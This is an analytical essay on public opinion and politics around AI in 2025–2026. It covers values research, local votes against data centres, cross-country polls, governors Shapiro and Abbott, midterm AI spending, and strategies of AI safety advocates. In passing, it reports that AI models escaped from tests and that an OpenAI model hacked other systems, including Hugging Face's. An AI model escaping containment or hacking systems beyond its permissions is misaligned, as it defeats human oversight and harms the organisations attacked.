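A person's general values might lead them to worry about AI without anyone telling them to. In May 2021, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and measured four values: individualism (the belief that people should look after themselves without interference from society), egalitarianism (the wish for more equality between groups), a general dislike of risk, and distrust of technology. They tested how well these values, along with characteristics such as age, education and political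 ideology, predicted opinions about AI.

The values helped explain people's views on AI. The full statistical model explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation of AI, compared with 8% for a version that gave the values no direct role. For careful management, the figures were 24% and 9%. Distrust of technology tended to go with less support for using AI, and individualism with more. Egalitarians were more supportive of AI than other people, although they usually have doubts about new technologies. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies.

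Distrust of technology explains less of people's concern about AI than it appears to, because the researchers measured it partly by asking whether people worried about where technology was leading and whether it had become dangerous and unmanageable. Agreeing is almost the same as saying that one worries about AI, so it doesn't explain why. The researchers also assumed that values shape opinions on AI and not the reverse, which a single survey can't establish.

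Values also change too slowly to explain recent trends. In 2021, conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI, and in 2020 Brewer and colleagues found slightly more opposition to it among Republicans than among Democrats. By September 2026, liberals were much more worried than conservatives that AI would end humanity. Americans' basic values can hardly have reversed in five years, but their idea of AI may have changed. An egalitarian who once pictured a computer making fair decisions may now picture a very rich company replacing its staff. Either events or politicians could have changed that picture, and we can't determine which from people's values alone.

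### Data centres

The clearest case of opposition growing without a lead from the president is resistance to the building of data centres, which house the computers that run AI. According to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years. Opposition spread across the country in the year before the November 2026 elections, and on 18 July 2026 opponents held protests nationwide, including one in Fredericksburg, Virginia, pictured in GZERO's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026).

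Money was a large part of the argument. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, co-founder of a community group in El Paso, Texas. He said that people in rural counties had noticed who was closing their schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. The research group Good Jobs First projects that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion.

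On 3 November, towns and counties in 10 states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centre construction (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Many Republican voters opposed data centres even though Trump had championed them.

These votes had consequences, so they are better evidence of settled views than poll answers are. But such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already strong, so the result doesn't mean 40 out of 41 American towns would vote the same way. Some candidates had also taken up the issue by then, which may have increased support.

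It is less clear how the voters felt about AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes concern about energy bills, land use and local control as well as the rapid growth of AI. Someone could vote against a data centre for the same reasons they would vote against a large warehouse. The Annenberg surveys suggest that many people view data centres and AI separately, since opposition to local data centres rose sharply in both parties during 2026 while pessimism about AI's effect on the country fell slightly.

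A survey experiment could test this by describing the same building to everyone but telling half that it would run AI and half that it would store photographs and bank records. If opposition were equally strong in both groups, the ballot results would be evidence of concern about noise, water and electricity prices, and only weak evidence of fear of AI. Even then, a local campaign could lead to wider distrust, because a resident who first objected to her electricity bill may come to doubt what AI companies say about other things.

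### Why countries differ

People in many countries worry about AI without having American party leaders to follow. Ipsos finds more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. But *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries. A separate Pew survey of 37 countries found concern especially widespread in rich ones.

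Governments might be responsible for some of these differences. The European Union has emphasised precaution, and Europeans are relatively nervous about AI. China's government has promoted rapid development, and Chinese people tend to be optimistic. The United States doesn't fit this pattern, because American policy has emphasised innovation while Americans favour safety. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and small enough in China to be due to chance.

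Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who trusted their government were no more or less likely to support regulating AI. This doesn't rule out government influence on opinion, because the result combines seven countries whose governments want different things. If trust in government made Germans more cautious about AI and Indians less cautious, the two effects could cancel out.

Economic prospects fit the pattern better. People in countries that are still growing richer may see AI as part of that growth, while people in rich countries may think they have more to lose. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest a similar explanation for China and India. It could hold even if people don't expect AI to create jobs. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports pessimism about both jobs and inequality, but people may expect to gain in other ways, such as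 cheaper medical advice, or may accept job losses in exchange for growth.

Differences in experience probably explain some of the remaining variation in concern. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 63% of Americans would consider a data centre next door bad news, two to three times the share in European countries. It also argues that job losses attributed to AI have not yet begun in Europe. But up to 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain see AI as harmful, whereas positive and neutral views dominate among similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. Britain has had less conflict over data centres than the United States, so local construction can't be the whole reason. The British read and watch a lot of American media, so some of their worry may have come from American experts and commentators. This is a guess, but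 if it is right, elites have influenced opinion across a border.

Economic prospects therefore seem to explain the differences between regions best, while experience helps explain why Americans are so hostile to data centres. This conclusion is tentative because each comparison covers so few countries, and people in some countries may simply give more positive answers to surveys. Countries differ less on what to do about AI. Sacchi and Buzzelli report majorities for an independent authority to oversee AI in all 11 countries, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology did not predict support for regulation. That could change. The polling company Focaldata discussed AI as a coming political division in *AI as the next political divide*, an October 2026 guest post for Sam Freedman's newsletter.

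### Other kinds of elites, and shallow opinions

Journalists, screenwriters and some local organisers reach large audiences, so by a broad definition they are elites. Concern that came from them therefore came from elites, even though it formed without national politicians.

Not all of these sources influence people by signalling where they stand. Few people who have seen *The Terminator*, for example, know what its writers think about regulating AI. An organiser who shows her neighbours how a data centre would affect their electricity bills is giving them information, while a neighbour who signs her petition because his pastor signed it is following a cue. Most local campaigns probably involve both, and vote totals can't show how much of each.

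Another objection is that early unease about AI may have been too shallow to count as an opinion. In 2021 about 45% of Americans expected AI to benefit society, and few held strong views either way. They also gave much the same answers about AI in medicine, policing, weapons and other uses. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 students on a graduate AI course, most of whom worked in technology, and these students distinguished much more between the uses. In autumn 2026 Navigator Research found a rise in AI's favourability within a month that would be large for a firmly held opinion.

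Other evidence suggests that the unease is more than a passing reaction. People's views in March 2020 strongly predicted their views that autumn, and Ipsos has found little overall change since 2023. But totals can stay stable while people change their minds in both directions, as Converse found in the 1950s.

How concerned people seem about AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask. GZERO describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Yet very few American voters named AI as a top issue in mid-2026. People can expect AI to be a serious problem in 2030 and still vote based on food prices this year.

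Leaders could weaken this unease as a political force by taking it up, though they might be expected to strengthen it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concluded that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people.

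## Politicians who followed voters on AI

Some politicians changed position on AI after their voters became uneasy about it. In 2026, governors of both parties who had promoted data centres began to restrict them, and Democrats thinking of running for president talked much more about technology. It is harder to tell whether they were following voters, because politicians also react to donors, one another and the same news voters see.

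### How voters influence politicians

Voters can replace a politician who disagrees with them, or the politician can change position first to avoid losing. The political scientists James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson called the second process rational anticipation in *Dynamic Representation* (1995) and found signs of both processes in American national policy. Anticipation is hard to observe when it works, because a politician who changes position in time avoids the defeat she feared.

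Voters react to what governments do, too. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. His basic equation is:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it already has, and R is its demand for more. People tell pollsters that the government is doing too little when R is positive and too much when R is negative. Wlezien tested this on American opinion about spending on defence and five social programmes. Demand for further increases fell when spending went up and rose when spending went down.

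Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public wants AI rules with a strictness of 7 out of 10 and the existing rules are at 3, so the gap between them, R, is 4. An accident then raises the preferred level to 8, and Congress passes laws that bring the rules up to 6. R falls to 2, although people want stricter rules than they did before the accident. So if fewer people said the government was doing too little about AI, that wouldn't necessarily mean they had become less worried. The thermostat model also predicts that demand for more regulation falls as rules get stricter only if people notice what the government has done, which is doubtful for technical rules on AI developers.

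Leaders and voters can influence each other at the same time, so a match between their views doesn't show who influenced whom. Marco Steenbergen, Erica Edwards and Catherine de Vries (2007), in *Who's Cueing Whom?*, tried to separate these two effects on the issue of European integration. They combined surveys of party supporters in the European Union with experts' ratings of where the parties stood. They estimated two equations together, one for how supporters influenced parties and one for how parties influenced supporters.

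Models of this kind rely on earlier positions. A party's latest shift can't have caused the part of its supporters' current view that was predictable from their view years ago. If the party's position follows that predictable part, supporters are probably influencing the party. The same reasoning in reverse tests whether the party influences them. Steenbergen and his colleagues found influence in both directions. But the method assumes that supporters' old views affect the party today only through their current views, which could be wrong if, for example, party leaders still remember an old revolt. It also needs years of data on both the party and its supporters, and American party leaders haven't had clear positions on AI for long enough.

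A politician who wants to follow voters may misread them. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron used surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 state-level politicians estimated their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it most. One likely reason is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators, so legislators heard from an unrepresentative group. On AI, politicians probably hear far more from company lobbyists and from people living near a proposed data centre than from people who are mildly worried about chatbots.

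### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, cities and townships, one in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, with 524 responses, and one in spring 2023 with 504. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which narrowed the partisan gap from 32 points to 16. If about 200 of the officials in each year were Republicans, the margin of error on their 25-point rise would be about 9 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

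The officials could have been following voters, since Pew found a 14-point rise in public concern between December 2022 and August 2023. But 57% of them thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so most had little to gain at the next election by matching voters' views. Officials also became more pessimistic themselves, with the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rising from 35% to 55%. The simplest explanation is that officials and voters were reacting to the same news. Republican officials can hardly have been following their national leaders, who had no settled position on AI at the time.

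### Two governors change course on data centres

Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promoted data centres before restricting them. Both were up for re-election in November 2026. The table is based mainly on Spotlight PA's *Data center politics take over PA midterms* (2026) and *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026).

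| Date | Shapiro | Abbott |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | | Says he wants Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development" |
| February 2026 | Promotes data centres as a way to compete with China | |
| May | Meets residents of Archbald, a borough with six proposed data centre campuses | |
| June | | Orders that data centres pay for the electrical infrastructure they need |
| 3 August | | Pauses new connections to the state's main electricity grid |
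| 18 August | Signs an order that makes voluntary standards for data centres binding | |
| 21 September | | Stops new environmental permits for data centres |

In Pennsylvania, public opposition clearly came first. Shapiro was still promoting data centres in February, according to the columnist S.E. Cupp in *Trump on wrong side of AI issue*. That month, 68% of the state's voters opposed having a data centre in their community. By July, 74% did, according to *New Poll* (2026), an article in the gas industry newsletter Marcellus Drilling News.

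But if two-thirds of voters were already opposed in February, the level of opposition can't explain why Shapiro waited until August, and a further 6 points is a small change. The issue had probably become more salient. Candidates in at least 20 competitive legislative races were taking positions on data centres, and Shapiro's Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, was attacking him on the issue. In July, 24% of voters approved of his handling of data centres and 34% disapproved.

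Shapiro attributed his decision to "the feedback I've gotten from people in their communities". He described walking along the edge of a baseball field in Archbald where a corner of one data centre was planned. His account may be true, but a politician would much rather say he listened to parents than say he read a poll. The local protests and the polls also pointed the same way, so his decision doesn't show which influenced him more.

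Garrity's campaign blamed donors for Shapiro's early enthusiasm. Spotlight PA notes that each donor the campaign named often gives to politicians and has many other interests before public officials. Donors could help explain why Shapiro's order wasn't stronger. The Express' *Gov. Shapiro signs data center executive order. Critics say it falls short* (2026) points out that the order was not a moratorium and left the state's tax incentives in place. But donations from developers can't easily explain why he turned against developers.

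Shapiro may not have acted mainly out of fear of losing to Garrity either, since he led her 59% to 34% in an October poll, Quinnipiac University's *PA Governor's Race* (2026). However, the poll came after the order, and the order may have helped him. He was also a possible 2028 presidential candidate and could have been thinking about a later election.

*Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* (Aton and Marshall, 2026) reports that the order would effectively halt projects that local officials opposed. If the public behaves like a thermostat, demand for further action should have fallen after the order. Yet in late November, The Center Square's *Pennsylvanians want action in Harrisburg on data centers, pollster says* (2026) still described public demand for action as intense. The order may have been too weak to satisfy people, or many may not have known about it.

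Governor Abbott's stated reason for pausing new data centre approvals in Texas was electricity demand, which might worry a governor even if no voter had complained. He said the grid operator was reviewing requests for about 474 gigawatts of new demand, more than five times the state's record peak, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres (KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*).

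However, Abbott's August order also required developers to report their water use, tax breaks and effects on local communities, which were concerns raised by residents rather than engineers. *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits* (Lee, 2026) reports that rural voters and lawmakers from both parties had become alarmed by the growth of data centres. A national poll in June found that only a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction, but it doesn't show what Texans thought. In July, New York had become the first state to impose a moratorium, so Abbott could have been copying another governor. He wasn't following Trump, his party's leader, who was championing data centres.

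Abbott's pause could delay about 300 large data centres, but many other projects fell outside it (KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026)). We would expect a limited measure with a strong message from a politician who wants to satisfy voters without driving the industry away, though the pause's narrow scope could also reflect the limits of his powers.

Associated Press' *Shapiro signs executive order limiting data center development* (2026) reports that more governors were changing their stance or adding restrictions as the elections approached and public opinion soured. Voters' influence, direct or through local protest, best explains both reversals. However, the reversals concerned data centres, and neither governor was restricting what AI companies could build inside them.

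Even on data centres, a politician could misread the public by relying on one poll. In July, 64% of Republican voters in Pennsylvania opposed a data centre in their own community. In a poll of 760 likely voters on 17–21 August, Republicans favoured building AI data centres by 51% to 42%, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Buried in New PA Poll* (2026). The results probably differ mainly because the August question didn't ask about people's own communities. The polls also sampled different groups of voters, and Shapiro's order, signed during the August poll, may have made some Republicans view data centres more favourably.

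### Warnings to Republicans

In a December 2025 memo obtained by the news site NOTUS, the Republican strategist Chapin Fay warned his party's leaders in Congress against preemption. He called the technology industry "historically unpopular" and advised Republicans to show voters, especially young ones, that they did not side with it. Polls had already found that Trump's voters opposed preemption, but no Republican had yet lost an election over it. The memo is a clear example of anticipation, at least by an adviser, because Fay was trying to predict how voters would react.

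Representatives Byron Donalds and Clay Higgins, both Republicans, held the position on state AI laws that the polls favoured, but gave other reasons for it. Donalds opposed a blanket federal ban on the laws, but told NOTUS he didn't think voters would turn against Republicans over them. Higgins wanted states to be free to experiment and said he didn't care about the politics. They may have meant what they said, since many Republicans have long defended the powers of the states, but few politicians would admit to following a poll.

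### Why both parties held back in September 2026

In *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Janssen (2026) writes that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September led many politicians to call for immediate action. But within days, several reports described politicians in both parties as unwilling to do what their voters wanted.

For *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, Winsor (2026) interviewed five Democratic pollsters and strategists, who all said the party should be more aggressive towards the AI industry. They blamed the party's reluctance on money, timid leaders and short-term campaign incentives. Winsor made a partial exception for data centres. A week later, according to Politico reporting quoted in *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026), Democratic consultants in three of the most competitive House races were privately telling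 candidates to avoid talking about AI regulation. The consultants feared that technology groups would spend heavily against any candidate who raised it.

That advice can make sense even when most voters want strict rules. Suppose a candidate would gain only 1 point by supporting them, because few of the many voters who agree with her will base their vote on this issue. If she expects the industry to respond with advertisements that reduce her support by 3 points, she will keep quiet no matter how many voters agree with her. If the threat is enough to keep her quiet, the industry may never have to pay for the advertisements.

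Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argues that both parties were ignoring the public, but his main evidence about voters is weak. A Politico survey asked more than 2,000 adults to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Overall, 62% said they would stop, including 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans. Wilkins concludes that a pro-AI presidential candidate would lose badly to an anti-AI one, but it is hard to predict how people would vote from their answers about such an extreme situation.

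The evidence that candidates are reluctant to speak about AI is stronger for Democrats than for Republicans, and it comes mostly from strategists, who may not know why candidates stay silent. Still, it is a serious problem for the idea that politicians simply follow public opinion on AI. Governors restricted data centres where residents had organised against particular projects. By contrast, the people who wanted rules for AI developers were numerous but not as well organised, and the industry could threaten to spend money against the candidates they supported.

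### Democrats prepare for 2028

Potential Democratic candidates for president in 2028 were less cautious. On 18 September, the Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) described them as hurrying to respond to growing public anxiety. A politician considering a 2028 run has less to fear from an advertising campaign in November 2026 than a candidate in a close House race.

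Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report on a study of 21 possible candidates, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Researchers counted references to technology in nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases between 1 January and 15 October. References nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases, where technology became the second most common topic after jobs and the economy.

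Voters had been turning against AI since at least spring 2025, before this increase began. But OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had escaped from tests, and Coxon resigned in September. Politicians would probably have posted about both events even if the polls hadn't moved. The study also counted mentions of technology in general, and the press releases it counted often concerned data centres or phone bans in schools. The organisation that commissioned the study campaigns for technology regulation, so it had an interest in showing that Democrats were taking up the subject.

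By the end of October, some Democrats were willing to campaign on AI in close races too. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports on $4 million of advertisements against Republicans in four House districts. The ads would test how much voters' anxiety about AI mattered, which suggests the party still didn't know whether the issue would win votes.

### AI in the midterm elections

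*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reported that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll for the 3 November elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a survey that began in late May, only 6% of registered voters had named AI as one of their top two issues. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the exit poll also asked about data centres and voters could call many issues major, whereas the survey limited them to two. The exit poll figure also doesn't show which way AI moved people's votes, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them, as Cohen's students showed.

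Political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, according to figures available on 6 November. Groups that favour light regulation, financed largely by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $27.9 million. Groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's political influence spent $44.4 million. Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First, one of the networks in this second camp, so AI companies or their executives helped fund both sides.

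The industry's main network, Leading the Future, lost three competitive races but won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th congressional district. Two groups opposed to the industry's influence, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted ten people between them, and all ten lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

Nine of the ten targets were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day. If each of those nine already had an 80% chance of losing without the groups' efforts, and the races were independent, all nine would lose 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The real figure would be higher because a national swing affects many races at once. The swing can't easily explain the defeat of the tenth target, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is very little evidence.

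Public First provides a better test because it supported candidates from both parties. Of the candidates Gage lists it as backing, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If its money or its position on AI had decided these races, its Republicans should have done better. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Party seems to explain these results better than AI money or positions on AI do. The comparison is rough because the groups chose which races to enter and some seats were safe.

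Researchers could learn more by comparing the Republicans these groups targeted with similar Republicans they did not target, or by running advertisements about AI in randomly chosen areas. The results on data centres are easier to interpret because local ballot measures asked people to vote on construction itself, not on a candidate with many other positions.

Politicians may still treat the midterms as voters' judgment on AI. If a senator believes that nine Republicans lost their races because of AI, she may start to support stricter rules, even if they really lost because of the economy or Trump's unpopularity. Voters would then have changed her position without meaning to, and she would be following her own guess about why they voted that way.

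## Whether to persuade leaders or the public first

Advocates who worry about AI risk follow three main strategies. Some brief officials and experts, some organise the public, and some look for speakers Republicans and Democrats already trust. All three rely partly on research about cues and partly on beliefs about lobbying, campaigning and lawmaking, which the research can't confirm or refute.

### Leaders first

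If voters follow leaders they trust, advocates could persuade a few hundred people and let them persuade everyone else:

1. Most people won't study AI risk and will take their view of it from leaders they trust. *(Cue research.)*
2. Advocates can persuade some of those leaders. *(Needs evidence about lobbying.)*
3. The leaders will then speak up, and voters will hear them. *(The first half needs evidence about politicians' incentives, the second is cue research.)*
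4. They will win over more people than they put off. *(Cue research.)*
5. Once voters have followed, strict rules will become law. *(Needs a view on how opinion becomes law.)*

Advocates who favour this strategy don't always rely on voters following anyone. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, recommends policymakers because lobbying them is quicker than changing the opinions of the public, and because an issue is less likely to become partisan if fewer people are arguing about it. Its author points out that officials deal with biological weapons and asteroids without any popular demand. That argument has different premises:

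1. Officials will adopt rules that voters haven't asked for. *(Needs a view on how laws get made.)*
2. Advocates can persuade enough officials sooner than they could persuade enough voters. *(Needs evidence about lobbying.)*
3. A public campaign could divide voters by party and make rules harder to pass. *(Partly cue research.)*

The first premise looks doubtful for AI. No industry makes money from asteroids, whereas AI companies can spend heavily to fight rules they dislike. Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions largely decide policy when the public isn't paying attention. In the United States, they expect that to favour the AI industry because of the industry's lobbying power and the Trump administration's views.

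The most ambitious attempt to persuade officials is *The Direct Institutional Plan* by ControlAI, a British campaign group. The group designs policies to prevent superintelligence and then tries to "inform every relevant person in the democratic process", including civil servants and journalists. In a pilot lasting less than three months, more than 20 members of Britain's legislatures publicly supported its campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, reports in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that after little more than a year the group had briefed over 150 lawmakers and had 112 supporters. He calls persuasion "literally the easiest step", because lawmakers naturally care about staying alive. He considers it harder to get their attention, tell them about a danger that most have never heard of, and find something each can do.

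A critic who replied to Alfour counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112 signatories. The critic looked up five of them at random and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Alfour answered that he was mainly showing that experts had been wrong to call the subject too extreme for politicians. The signatures support that narrower claim. But a politician risks much less by signing than by voting against a powerful industry, and nothing suggests that constituents noticed.

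### The public first

The case for going to the public starts from the concern that polls already find:

1. Many people already worry about AI. *(Needs opinion polls.)*
2. Their worry doesn't depend on leaders, so it will last even if leaders dismiss it. *(Cue research.)*
3. Campaigners can turn the worry into votes, phone calls and protests. *(Needs evidence about campaigns.)*
4. Politicians will respond with new rules. *(Needs a view on how opinion becomes law.)*
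5. Those rules will reduce the dangers that campaigners have in mind. *(Needs a view on AI policy.)*

Felix de Simone is an organising director at PauseAI US, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a pause was already popular and "it's our job to tap into that popularity". John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, similarly thinks people need persuading "that they can make a difference" more than they need persuading that superintelligence is bad, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

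Few people have so far protested over advanced AI itself. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Opponents of data centres have organised on a far larger scale, but the two governors who responded to them did not restrict what AI companies could build in the centres.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht objects mainly to the fifth premise. He argues that useful policies change as the technology does, and that mass movements can't easily change their demands. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been out of date by the time he wrote. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht expects members to drift towards more familiar causes, such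 as opposing technology companies in general, and politicians to satisfy them with rules that do little for safety.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group with supporters on the left and right, replies that Congress will act on AI whether or not advocates take part, and that the groups that have organised will shape the result. If safety advocates stay out, McCoy argues, their concerns "will be left out". This is a good argument against avoiding mass politics, but it doesn't show that safety advocates could keep a movement focused on the dangers they care about most.

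Leicht also thinks organised campaigning could make existing concern less useful. In his account, the Senate rejected preemption in 2025 because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If advocates had paid to build that opposition, the other side could have called it fake. So his alternative to a mass movement also depends on public opinion, but he would rather not be seen organising it.

### Messengers in both parties

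The third strategy tries to stop AI risk from becoming one party's property:

1. People accept a warning more readily from someone who shares their loyalties or values. *(Cue research.)*
2. If only one party's leaders give the warning, the other party's voters may turn against it. *(Cue research.)*
3. Both parties contain credible people who will give it, and who will keep giving it if their own leader disagrees. *(Needs knowledge of particular politicians.)*
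4. Hearing it from both sides will keep support broad. *(Cue research, with mixed results.)*
5. Rules with support in both parties pass more easily and last longer. *(Needs a view on how opinion becomes law.)*

AE Studio, a company that researches how to make AI do what people intend, spent part of 2024 explaining AI risk to Republican lawmakers and staff. Its essay *Making a conservative case for alignment* reports that they were receptive when the speakers came across as fellow conservatives. It calls for "more genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)" to do this work. They may be hard to find, since over 98% of the AI safety researchers and effective altruists the company had surveyed did not identify as conservative. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has funded much AI safety work.)

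The essay also described Donald Trump as probably sympathetic to the basic concern, partly because he had called "super duper AI" frightening. Less than two years later, he called the danger a hoax. A leader's passing sympathy is therefore poor evidence that he will go on to warn the public.

Republicans who opposed preemption in 2025 are a better model. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a letter in which 17 Republican governors praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" before rejecting the plan to block state laws. A Republican voter could agree with that letter without opposing Trump. But the governors were defending their states' powers, so a voter could also agree with them and still think AI was harmless.

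Parties also have reasons to compete over AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center pointed out in its report on an early 2026 survey that either party could gain by convincing the public it had the right approach. *Preventing AI safety politicization* proposes annual briefings for both parties and a confidential database where companies would record accidents, as in aviation. Shared facts might make it harder for either party to distort events, but the history of climate change suggests that they wouldn't be enough on their own to prevent politicization.

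Other proposals avoid politicians. *Messages, frames and messengers* suggests training doctors, scientists and religious leaders to talk to people who aren't looking for information about AI. Its model is Climate Outreach, a British charity that divides the public into seven groups by their values, studies whom each group trusts, and shares the results for free. The author expects only modest effects. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes that advocates go to town halls, unions and churches themselves. Other advocates are recruiting people who already have an audience. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described a training event for video makers who usually covered subjects such as romance novels and tech tips.

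Recruiting messengers can damage the independence that made them credible. Joe Allen, a close associate of Steve Bannon, helped found Humans First. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called the group a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists had built to infiltrate the right. The article is hostile and doesn't show that anyone stopped listening to Allen, but conservatives who believed it would have had a reason to treat him as the other side's spokesman.

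### Influential leaders and persuadable ones

Even if voters take most of their opinions from elites, advocates shouldn't necessarily persuade elites first, because the ones they can persuade may not be the ones the public trusts. A member of the House of Lords might agree with ControlAI after one meeting, but most British voters couldn't name her. Advocates may never get to meet a president, who has millions of loyal followers.

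The heads of AI companies are famous and some already warn about AI, but they didn't persuade conservatives in focus groups run by Engagious. For its second round of groups, the firm replaced their names with an account of one of the escapes of 2026, in which an OpenAI model hacked other systems, including some at the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the firm also changed other parts of its script and focus groups are small. But a real event may persuade people who distrust every available messenger.

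Asking people whom they trust gives only a partial answer. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults, 49% said they would be very likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it. Only 13% said this about information a business had verified, and 12% about information from someone they agreed with politically. The last figure is probably too low, because people underestimate how much their party influences them, as Cohen's students did.

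Trust also depends on who is in power. By February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but Democrats had almost no favourable view of them two years later. An official or executive who could reassure both parties one year might reach only one of them the next.

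Even a trusted leader can do harm if the other party's voters move away from her. A poll for Demand Progress offers tentative evidence of this. Democrats split 57% to 30% over a bill to block state AI laws when they weren't told who sponsored it. They split 71% to 14% when they were later told that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill and asked what Democratic leaders should do about it. The questions also differed in wording, so Trump's name may explain only part of the difference.

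### What the January 2026 survey tested

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, provides less direct evidence about messengers than it first appears to. Toscano and Stone asked almost 6,200 Americans for their reactions to statements by five public figures. They included extra respondents in six states, five of them Republican. The table shows the national results.

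| Speaker | Statement, in brief | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI should cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The United States should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
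| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* describes voters as agreeing more with the pope and Hawley than with Andreessen. But Toscano and Stone showed people the statements without names, so unless people recognised a quotation, they were reacting only to the words. The result therefore does not show that the pope is a better messenger.

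Showing the names wouldn't have solved the problem, because each speaker would still have had a different statement. Hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, while Andreessen made a much bolder claim, which 31% of people disagreed with. To separate the effect of the speaker from that of the statement, researchers would have to pair statements and speakers at random. Five statements and five speakers make 25 combinations. If each of 6,200 respondents saw one, there would be about 248 responses per combination, with a margin of error of about 6 points on each. Any of the five speakers would also have to be a plausible source for every statement.

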